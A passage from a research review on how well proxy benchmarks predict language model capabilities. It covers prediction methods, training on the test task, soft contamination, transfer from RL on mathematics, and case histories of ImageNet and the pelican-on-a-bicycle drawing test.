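| Item response theory (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression was among the best methods for similar models but among the worst for stronger ones, because the relationship between the sampled questions and the full score was different for them. Chance wasn't the main problem, since asking four times as many questions barely helped. GP-IRT, which uses S-shaped curves, lost much less accuracy. This fits Ruan and colleagues' finding that S-shaped curves extrapolated well from small models to larger ones.

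The adjusted average was the only method that beat the plain average for stronger models. It takes the model's average on the sampled questions, uses other models' answers to estimate whether those questions are easier or harder than the rest, and corrects for the difference. Its advantage was small and had nearly disappeared at 200 questions. Even for similar models, the plain average over twice as many questions beat every other method.

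The plain average stays accurate for stronger models because it uses a random sample of questions from the benchmark it estimates and doesn't depend on other models. A proxy from a different task always needs a relationship fitted to earlier models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* is about shortened benchmarks, but the problem it describes should be worse for single-task proxies.

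The test is harder than what most evaluators face because it leaves out every model between the median and the top 30%, while an evaluator can usually include last month's leading models. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) makes earlier models' answers easier to use. Its method compares the text of models' answers and works even if the earlier models answered different questions, but it still needs answers from earlier models.

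Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a more realistic test on 27 models released from early 2025 up to GPT-5.1. For each model, they fitted their method only to earlier models, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten.

The improvement is partly an artefact, because the median error includes the revealed scores, each counted as a prediction with no error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are revealed, about three quarters of the real predictions have errors larger than the median over all 30. This hardly matters when only one score is revealed, so the figure of 9.20 points is the most reliable of the three. It is also the closest to the accuracy of a single-task proxy, though a carefully chosen proxy should do somewhat better than a score picked at random.

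Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted results for the newest third of the models better when they fitted their method to the middle third than when they used the oldest third. Removing all benchmarks in the target's category didn't clearly change accuracy, but removing all benchmarks that correlated with the target at 0.85 or more reduced it. An evaluator should therefore choose a proxy by how well it has tracked the target among recent models, even if the two cover different subjects.

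Kearns tested prediction on new tasks and higher-scoring models together. He left out one of 19 reasoning tasks at a time and estimated models' abilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relationship between those abilities and the left-out task on the lowest 80% of that task's scores, and tested the prediction on the top 20%. His statistical model, in which an AI model's size affects several abilities, had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' approach and 3.56 for predicting from size alone. These errors were measured on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.

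All three predicted the top scores less accurately than the scores used for fitting, but model size did much worse than either measure based on other tasks. Kearns's advantage over Ruan and colleagues' approach wasn't statistically significant. His model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, and chance alone would produce 12 or more about 18% of the time. About 70% of the difference in average error came from a single task, working out when someone was free. His results support using benchmark scores instead of model size, but they don't show which statistical model best turns those scores into predictions.

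### Whether benchmark scores predict practical work

Companies and governments often care less about exam questions than about whether a model can do a job, and some newer benchmarks try to imitate paid work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used Artificial Analysis's results on 12 benchmarks to ask whether these economic benchmarks measure something that general tests miss. Four of the 12 were economic: GDPval, which has professional tasks; Terminal-Bench, which has command-line tasks; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, which test customer service with tools.

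The data covered 421 model configurations, counting each reasoning setting separately, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of the variance that the benchmarks share | 74.5% | Supported |
| The main factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30, the highest of any factor | 0.505 | Supported |
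| Much of its share reflects release date | Adjusting for date lowers the share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Not met |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor remains after adjusting for date | Only one factor remained | Not supported |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Improvement clearly above zero, and on most of the four benchmarks | Squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) | Supported with linear methods |

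The third hypothesis narrowly failed, but this matters little because the 95% interval for the change in the main factor's share ran from a 5-point increase to a 33-point decrease. The conflict between the results for the last two hypotheses is more interesting. Economic benchmarks didn't form their own factor, yet a three-factor summary predicted them better than a single index did.

Both results can be true because the tests require different amounts of evidence. The structural test used parallel analysis, which with only 96 rows detects a second factor only if it is strong, and this one was well below the threshold. The predictive test required only a small improvement that was consistent across models. Zhu concludes that researchers should run both tests and state which one supports their claims.

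The extra factors aren't specific to economic work, since they reduced the squared error slightly more for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. Their advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data less well. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed in the data, so some of the predictions could have come from similar tests.

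For an evaluator, the size of the errors matters more than the number of factors. Release date and model size alone predicted economic scores with an R² of 0.46. The average of the other 11 benchmarks raised this to 0.77, and three factors raised it to 0.81. Zhu found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks, which suggests that a typical single benchmark would have an R² of about 0.62, the same as the median for single benchmarks in the time-horizon test. A single proxy would therefore predict better than release date but worse than an average of many tests.

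A test that resembles the work may predict performance on it better than a general test. Zhu describes an earlier comparison of ten models in which benchmarks based on particular occupations usually predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks. Ten models are too few to show how large the advantage is.

GDPval is also a benchmark, so predicting its scores well doesn't guarantee predicting how useful a model will be to an employer, who may need it to handle missing information, changing instructions and mistakes that surface weeks later. Zhu notes that testing this would require an independent measure of professional work. He also took his models from a single snapshot and divided them at random for testing, so the results don't show how well the predictions would hold for stronger models released later.

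### One number or a profile of abilities

The results for economic benchmarks suggest that a few numbers per model predict slightly better than one. Krumdick and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how much data the evaluator has. When their program chose all the items in advance, a version that estimated one ability per model did about as well as a version that estimated several, until it had 32 items. At 128 items, when the program chose items based on each model's answers, the version with several abilities had a lower error on every task, and its advantage on mathematics had grown.

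The hardest model to predict was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 specialised in mathematics. Tracking several abilities greatly reduced the prediction error for this model, even with 16 items. An evaluator who relies on a single number may not know in advance that a new model is this specialised.

ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, extends the idea of a profile by using 18 scales to describe what a question demands, such as reasoning, attention or knowledge of a particular field. A language model rates every question on each scale using written definitions. A tested model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right.

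Suppose two models both get 60% on a proxy that mixes easy reasoning with obscure facts. One has an ability level of 4 for knowledge and 2 for reasoning, and the other has the reverse. On new logic puzzles that require level 3 reasoning and almost no knowledge, the single proxy score would predict the same result for both models, while the ability profiles would predict a much better result for the second.

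Because ADeLe rates the questions themselves, it can predict results on a task that no model has been tested on, which Krumdick and colleagues' program can't do. Zhou and colleagues tested ADeLe with 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They trained a predictor to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a given question correctly. It did better than predictors based on numerical representations of the question text or on a fine-tuned language model, and its advantage was greatest on new tasks and new benchmarks.

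Profiles require more testing than a single-task proxy because the evaluator needs questions at several levels on every scale. The predictions also depend on the scales covering what the new task demands. Someone who rates a week-long software project only on the reasoning and knowledge it requires might miss the ability to notice and recover from early mistakes, and the predicted success rate would then be too high.

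## Experiments on training for the test

Every prediction method so far assumes that a proxy score means the same thing for the next model as it did for earlier ones. Developers can break this assumption by training for the proxy, and tables of scores can't show when they have, because few developers publish their training data. Researchers get clearer evidence from experiments in which they train copies of one model in different ways, then compare the copies on the proxy and on other tests.

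### Practising the task without seeing the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, named the most common form of training for the test "training on the test task". Developers do this when they use knowledge of a test during training, for example by adding question-and-answer data or choosing web text according to its effect on benchmark scores.

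Training on the test task differs from contamination, in which the training data includes particular test questions, perhaps with their answers. A model can be trained on thousands of other four-option questions, and learn to answer with a letter, without any of the test questions appearing in its data. Removing leaked questions from the training data therefore deals with contamination but leaves the effect of practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt don't consider such practice cheating, and they doubt that anyone could detect or prevent it reliably.

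Researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of training compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

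The researchers also recreated the gap between newer and older models using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on the task data and left the originals unchanged. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models had beaten older ones. Fine-tuning both groups further on the same data reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each test.

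A third experiment separated practice from contamination by changing the format of the questions but not their content. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists four lettered options and the model picks one. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points, after adjusting for compute.

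| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the multiple-choice column were statistically significant. If newer models had memorised the ARC questions, they should have done better in both formats. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models had mainly improved at answering multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily know more.

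The evidence from GSM8K is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a weak model some mathematics as well as how to present an answer, so equal scores afterwards don't show that the models were equally good at mathematics before.

An evaluator who had calibrated MMLU as a proxy on older models would have overrated the newer ones. A multiple-choice proxy can also underrate small models. The older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² computing operations in training before they scored above chance on MMLU. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, models with less than a twentieth of that compute scored above chance.

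### Equal preparation before every test

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this correction into a general evaluation method. They tested 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks covering language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of every model on that benchmark's training questions. They tried three learning rates, kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, and tested it. This gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models.

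They ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, τ.

| Measure | Models as released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average τ among language-understanding tests | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Average τ between language-understanding and question-answering tests | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Average τ between perplexity and benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.74 |
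| Variance explained by the first principal component | 70% | 86% |

Agreement rose after fine-tuning for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The 2025 preprint, which used fixed training settings, reported a similar rise, from 0.51 to 0.74. In the final version, two typical benchmarks ranked about 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before fine-tuning and about 12% afterwards. If scores follow a bell curve, the final version's average agreement corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.73 before fine-tuning and 0.93 afterwards.

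Preparing all models equally for a test makes it a better proxy by removing part of the task-specific component of their scores. That component includes both how well a model suits the task and how much its developer happened to prepare it. Suppose two models know the same amount of science, but one has practised multiple-choice questions and scores 60 while the other scores 45. If the same fine-tuning brings both to 65, the proxy no longer favours the first. In a one-factor model with equal loadings, raising the correlation from 0.73 to 0.93 would require removing about four fifths of the task-specific variance.

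The smallest models have only 70 million parameters and probably score near chance on many tests as released, so their order is random. Lifting them above chance may explain some of the improvement, since it would increase agreement even if every developer had prepared its models equally. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The method may work less well on tests like those.

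The perplexity results help to rule out the possibility that fine-tuning created the agreement by making all the models alike. For base models, perplexity before any fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The models couldn't have memorised the text used to measure perplexity, because it dated from 2025, after their release. Perplexity could therefore be a useful proxy for what a base model can learn to do, and it takes very little compute. It worked much worse for instruction-tuned models (0.51), because instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

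Train-before-test takes a lot of compute. The study tried three learning rates and needed nearly 4,400 training runs. An evaluator also needs a training set for each test, which many benchmarks no longer provide, and permission to fine-tune the model, which some commercial developers don't readily give. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators could run fewer benchmarks, since each would better predict results on the others.

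The method also differs from an ordinary test because it measures a model's potential, meaning how well it does after preparation, rather than how well it does now. A model that knows a lot of medicine but ignores instructions could rank high after fine-tuning and still be useless to someone who runs it as released. A company that wants to use a model as released should therefore test it without fine-tuning. Potential matters more to someone who plans to adapt a model, or who worries about how others might adapt one with open weights.

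### Near-copies of test questions

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study training data that contain problems equivalent to test questions but worded differently. They call this soft contamination, and it falls between format practice and a leaked test. They searched the data of Olmo 3, a model with published training data, and found near-copies of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and of 76% of a set of CodeForces contest problems. Developers usually filter out test questions by searching for matching text. The best filter of this kind that the researchers tried removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces near-copies and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

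To measure the effect, they split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or near-copies of one half. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step answers used in training. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark and training | Copied half | Other half | Related benchmark |
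|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (story puzzles), no training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, most altered near-copies | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids), no training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP (programming), no training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
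| MBPP, near-copies | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by more than 20 points on questions it had never seen in any form. Training on other data that covered similar topics but contained no near-copies of MuSR questions barely changed its score. The gain on unseen questions is similar to what psychologists found when people retook mental tests, where changing only the surface of the items removed little of the gain. New questions of the same kind would therefore not reveal that a model had been trained for the test.

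The benchmark related to MuSR is a set of detective stories, and scores on it didn't change. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing gives about 24%, so the stories may have been too hard to show an improvement.

Results differed on the other two benchmarks. Paraphrases barely helped on ZebraLogic, but Olmo 3's original training data already included about half of that test word for word, so the result is hard to interpret. Training on near-copies of MBPP problems also raised the HumanEval score by 12 points. Varied near-copies of programming problems are ordinary programming practice. Exact copies helped mostly with the copied questions. The standard errors on MBPP are over 3 points, so the 7-point gain on its other half could be chance.

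Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic rate of near-copies. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are near-copies of any given MBPP problem, and added near-copies of half the MuSR questions, at that rate per question, to 10,000 ordinary examples. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than versions trained without the near-copies. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the version without near-copies got worse during training. Although the rate per question was low, copying 125 questions at once made one training example in twenty a MuSR-style puzzle.

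### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Many developers now train models by reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Supervised fine-tuning, the other common method, trains the model to imitate worked solutions, often from a stronger model. Mathematics suits both methods and is also a popular proxy for general reasoning.

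In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the base model Qwen3-14B with each method, using the same mathematics questions. The copy trained by imitation learned from solutions generated by the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Test | Before | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
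| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (health sciences) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The two copies differ by only 3 points on MATH500, but by 19 on programming and 28 on following instructions. The imitation copy did much worse on most of the other tests, though not on science or planning. Models with similar proxy scores can therefore differ widely in other abilities, depending on how they were trained. Because the imitation copy is a distilled model, this is close to the comparison that evaluators need for such models. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 20 published models, where those trained by RL consistently carried over more of their mathematics gains to other tasks.

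Some of these gains probably come from learning how to present an answer. A base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, and a jump from 11% to over 65% on planning after training only on mathematics looks more like better formatting than a new ability to plan. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), for example, the base model scored 13% on MATH-500, largely because it didn't use the required answer template. Imitation training on other mathematics raised this to 55%, and RL to 65%.

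Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They compared 18 RL-trained models with the models they started from, on 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 2.87% in the fields used for training but fell by 3.19% in others. They then trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on other, knowledge-based subjects. Training on mathematics improved results in programming, and vice versa, but neither improved results in law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-based subjects improved results in both mathematics and programming.

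Differences between the starting models may explain much of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a base model, which could gain on almost any test by learning to answer properly. Hu and colleagues mostly chose models that could already follow instructions, and the one in their own training experiment had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Those models had less to gain this way, so the smaller transfer that Hu and colleagues found may be closer to what a developer can expect from further training of a capable model.

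An experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), reported in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fits this explanation. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Qwen was a base model, while Gemma was already instruction-tuned. The models also differ in family and size, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

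### Which skills carry over

How well training transfers also depends on the field being tested. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5 on 3,000 problems from one field at a time. Training in almost any field raised scores in mathematics, programming and science, but scores in logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables rose mainly after training in the same field. The researchers continued each run until its score levelled off, so that every copy had finished learning the answer format. They suggest that the model's original training already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and that any RL brings this knowledge out.

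*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports that explanation. RL raised HumanEval scores by about 24 points whether the training prompts came from mathematics, the web or chat, even though the mathematics and web prompts contained almost no programming. If scores on a mathematics proxy and a programming test rise together after RL, the model may only have become better at using what it had learned before RL.

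The difficulty of the training problems also matters. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, switching from mixed to harder mathematics problems raised the AIME 2024 competition score by 5.9 points but lowered the HumanEval score by 9.2. A developer who chose training data by its effect on a hard mathematics proxy would have made the model worse at simple programming.

In the same study, a proxy also ranked two models wrongly. Open-Reasoner-Zero and GURU both started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Open-Reasoner-Zero was then trained mainly on mathematics, and GURU on all six fields.

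| Test | Open-Reasoner-Zero | GURU |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.5 | 34.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.3 | 90.9 |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 0.5 | 45.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 38.3 | 55.5 |
| Average of 17 tests | 47.5 | 54.2 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero ranked first on both AIME and GPQA Diamond, but GURU had the better average across the 17 tests. That average favours GURU, which had trained on problems like those in many of the tests, including zebra puzzles. But GURU also led by 17 points on IFEval, which neither model's training targeted.

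Training on mathematics often improves results in other fields more than training in those fields improves results in mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which compares statistical bounds on accuracy, RL on mathematics improved results in all three other fields, while training on database queries lowered mathematics results by 4 points. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several solutions. Training on mathematics improved their choices in programming, but training on programming helped little with mathematics. One exception is *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which training a model to reason about code raised its mathematics scores by an average of 5.3 points.

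Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for this unevenness. They compared the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In their theory, RL strengthens the strategies that worked on the training problems. Performance on another task improves if the same strategies work there and declines if the task needs one that the model now seldom tries. *Gym-V* (2026) similarly found that the largest losses on visual tasks came from models applying a habit from training that was wrong for the new task. Such partial transfer fits Thomson's picture of overlapping skills better than the idea of a single general ability.

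A narrower choice of strategies also affects how well a proxy score predicts the results of repeated attempts. On most of the mathematics tests, the trained models solved more problems than before on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries. An evaluator who runs a proxy once per question could therefore see progress even though the model can solve fewer problems when given many tries. On a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved before training, however, first-try success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%.

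### How to recognise a narrow gain

Of these kinds of training, training on near-copies of test questions comes closest to raising only the proxy score, at least on MuSR. Practice with a test's format also raises scores on other tests in the same format, without adding much knowledge. Imitating mathematics solutions can improve science scores while damaging other abilities. RL on mathematics often improves programming and science as well, but it improves logic, law and medicine less reliably. RL on a mixture of fields has the broadest effect. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, it did about as well in each field as training on that field alone.

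Searching the training data is the most direct way to find narrow preparation, but outsiders can seldom do it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a careful check by developers, who compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for identical passages, close variants and similar meaning. The comparison of meaning matters most, because text filters missed many near-copies in Olmo 3's data. None of these checks would detect ordinary practice on a test's format.

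Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, propose a test for memorized questions that doesn't need the training data. A model rewrites each question, leaving out information and adding noise, and then answers from the rewritten versions. If it does better than with a faithful version, they suspect that the fragments have triggered a memory of the original. This is weak evidence, because they used only 100 questions and gave the model several noisy versions but only one faithful one. Several versions might help even a model that had never seen the question.

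Changing the answer format takes little effort and gave clear results on ARC and HellaSwag. Evaluators can also sort a model's errors by type. In *Where and What to Reward?*, RL reduced reasoning errors on MATH500 from 26.6% of answers to about 20%. Only 1.8% of answers before RL had correct reasoning in the wrong format, so the gain can't have come mainly from formatting. If evaluators can fine-tune the model, a small gain from task data is another clue that it had already been trained for the test. Newer models gained much less from task data than older ones did, probably for this reason, though a model that already scores near the maximum also has little room to improve.

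The strongest evidence comes from control tasks, because a rise in general ability should raise other scores too. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. One control may not be enough, since training on near-copies of MBPP also raised HumanEval scores. An evaluator could add a second control from a distant field and in a different format. If a model's score on a programming proxy rises by 15 points while its scores on another programming test and a test of legal reasoning stay flat, the gain is probably specific to the proxy. If both programming scores rise but the legal score doesn't, the model has probably improved at programming. Only a rise in all three would be good evidence of broader improvement, and the evaluator would still need to check that the model hadn't just learned to format its answers correctly.

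## Three case histories: ImageNet, the pelican drawing test and ARC-AGI

When people rely on a single test for years, the models, the uses of the test and the way evaluators run it all change together. This makes it harder than in a training experiment to tell why the test became a weaker predictor of broad capability. ImageNet, the pelican drawing prompt (which began as a joke) and the ARC-AGI puzzles have good enough public records to attempt an explanation.

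### ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. A model's accuracy is the share of unseen photographs it labels correctly. The test became central to computer vision after the neural network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and researchers spent the next decade designing networks that scored higher. They generally assumed that a network that did better on ImageNet would also do better on other images.

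Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested this assumption with 16 networks and 12 other datasets, on subjects such as food, birds, cars and textures. They used each network in three ways. For fixed features, they kept the ImageNet-trained network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. For fine-tuning, they continued training the whole network on the new images. They also trained the same design from scratch on the new images alone.

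ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with average accuracy on the 12 datasets when the models' features were kept fixed, 0.96 when the models were fine-tuned, and 0.55 when they were trained from scratch. The from-scratch correlation was 0.86 for the larger datasets but only 0.29 for the seven with fewer than 10,000 images. Because these correlations use average accuracy, the correlation with a single dataset would usually be lower.

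The 0.99 correlation also depended on Kornblith and colleagues retraining every network with the same settings. When they used the versions that developers had published, which had been trained with different settings, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. Four of these settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but together they affected accuracy on the other datasets about as much as switching from the best network to the worst. A developer who adopted such a setting for a tiny gain on ImageNet could therefore make the network's features much less useful for other datasets. Fine-tuning removed most of this effect.

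*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) ran a similar test on six datasets collected for practical purposes, using 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%. Each network was tuned carefully for each dataset. Higher ImageNet accuracy went with better results across all 19 networks, but most of the relationship disappeared among those above 70%. The last column below uses the slope of the fitted line, with every dataset's score on a scale from 0 to 100.

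| Dataset | What the network has to recognise | Correlation with ImageNet | Points gained per 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | Wild animals | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| APTOS 2019 | Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Human Protein Atlas | Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava | Leaf diseases | 0.12 | 0.2 |
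| EuroSAT | Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

Range restriction can't explain the difference from the earlier study, because Kornblith and colleagues' networks covered an even narrower range of ImageNet accuracy (71.6% to 80.8%) than those in this table. Averaging can't explain it either, because Fang and colleagues also ran their own procedure on CIFAR-10, one of the 12 original datasets, and found a strong correlation.

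With so few networks, none of the correlations in the table differs significantly from zero, and the true correlations could be moderately positive. Even then, higher ImageNet accuracy would bring little practical gain on most of the datasets. For example, if the true correlation for leaf diseases were 0.6, a network that scored ten points higher on ImageNet would still score only about one point higher on leaf diseases.

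Every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5% on the satellite images, which left almost no room for improvement. There was more room on the eye disease images, where the winners of a public competition had scored 0.936 on the competition's scale. Fang and colleagues raised their own networks' scores on this task by at least 0.03 with larger images, more data and altered copies of the training images. After these changes, the modest ResNet-50 scored 0.896, the same as Inception-ResNet v2, which had been one of the two best ImageNet networks in the earlier study. Choosing a network by its ImageNet score was not the way to get better results on the eye disease images.

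Fang and colleagues think the source of the images matters most. All 12 of the earlier datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did, so a network that learns web photographs well should do well on all of them. Hospitals, camera traps and satellites produce different images. The researchers ruled out the number of categories, the size of the datasets and the size of the networks as explanations, and they found that the practical datasets were further from ImageNet on a statistical measure of distance. But a dataset's apparent similarity to ImageNet was a poor predictor of how much it gained from better ImageNet networks. Microscope images gained the most, even though leaf photographs look much more like ImageNet.

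For each of the six practical datasets except the satellite images, a network's average result on the other five helped to predict its result on that dataset, even after adjusting for its ImageNet accuracy. Someone choosing a network for a new medical dataset would therefore do better to look at results on several practical datasets than at ImageNet alone.

### The pelican on a bicycle

Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, asked 16 language models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG file describes a picture in text, as a list of shapes with their colours and positions, so a model can write one even if it can't produce images directly. He chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such files existed for models to learn from. Each drawing costs very little, and anyone can judge it at a glance.

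The test became well known, and people began to ask whether developers were training for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) replied that they would get caught, because if a model drew an excellent pelican, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles. He added that the best models still drew badly, and quoted an OpenAI employee who denied that the company optimises for SVG art.

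Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, wrote that better pelicans had mostly come from more useful models. He described one exception, in which a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6, a 21-gigabyte file running on his laptop, drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released the same day. Opus got the bicycle's frame wrong, then made a different mistake with the frame at its highest reasoning setting.

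Willison tried one of his unpublished backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle, and preferred Qwen's drawing again, partly because of a comment about sunglasses in its code. He took this as a sign that Qwen's developers hadn't cheated. But he very much doubted that the small Qwen model was more powerful or useful than Opus, and concluded that the loose connection between how well a model draws pelicans and how useful it is no longer held.

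This was an informal judgment of five drawings by one person who knew which model had made each. Even a good proxy ranks some pairs of models in the wrong order. In the train-before-test study, two typical benchmarks ranked roughly a quarter of all pairs of models, as released, in opposite orders. Most of those pairs were models of similar ability, so a reversal between a laptop model and a leading one is more surprising than that figure suggests. Still, one such reversal can't show whether the correlation has fallen or was never as high as it looked.

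*Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) tested the suspicion about training more systematically. Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts and had seven models draw each one three times, for 1,008 drawings. GPT-5.6 Luna rated each drawing from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and how well the action fitted together, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

If developers had trained for Willison's prompt, their models might draw pelicans, bicycles or the combination unusually well. In the raw ratings, pelicans ranked only sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. But a bicycle has a frame, pedals and two matching wheels to get right, and a pelican may be harder to draw than a cat, so a model trained heavily on pelicans could still draw them worse than cats.

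Castillo used a regression to adjust for this. It uses all the models' scores to estimate how hard each of the 48 scenes is and how good each developer's model is in general. It then estimates how much better or worse each developer's model does on pelicans, on bicycles and on the exact combination. Suppose the average score for a pelican on a bicycle is 3.0, and one developer's model usually scores 0.2 above average. Its expected score is then 3.2. If it scores 3.6, and its other drawings of pelicans and bicycles are no better than usual, the extra 0.4 is a boost specific to Willison's prompt.

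| Extra effect | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelicans | −0.11 | +0.14 | None significant |
| Bicycles | −0.18 | +0.27 | Gemini 3.5 Flash significant (p = 0.022) |
| Pelican on a bicycle | Not given | +0.35 (GLM-5.2) | None significant |

With three effects tested for each of seven developers, there are 21 tests, and about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if there were no real effects. The one significant result, Gemini's, also fails the stricter threshold of about 0.002 that corrects for the number of tests.

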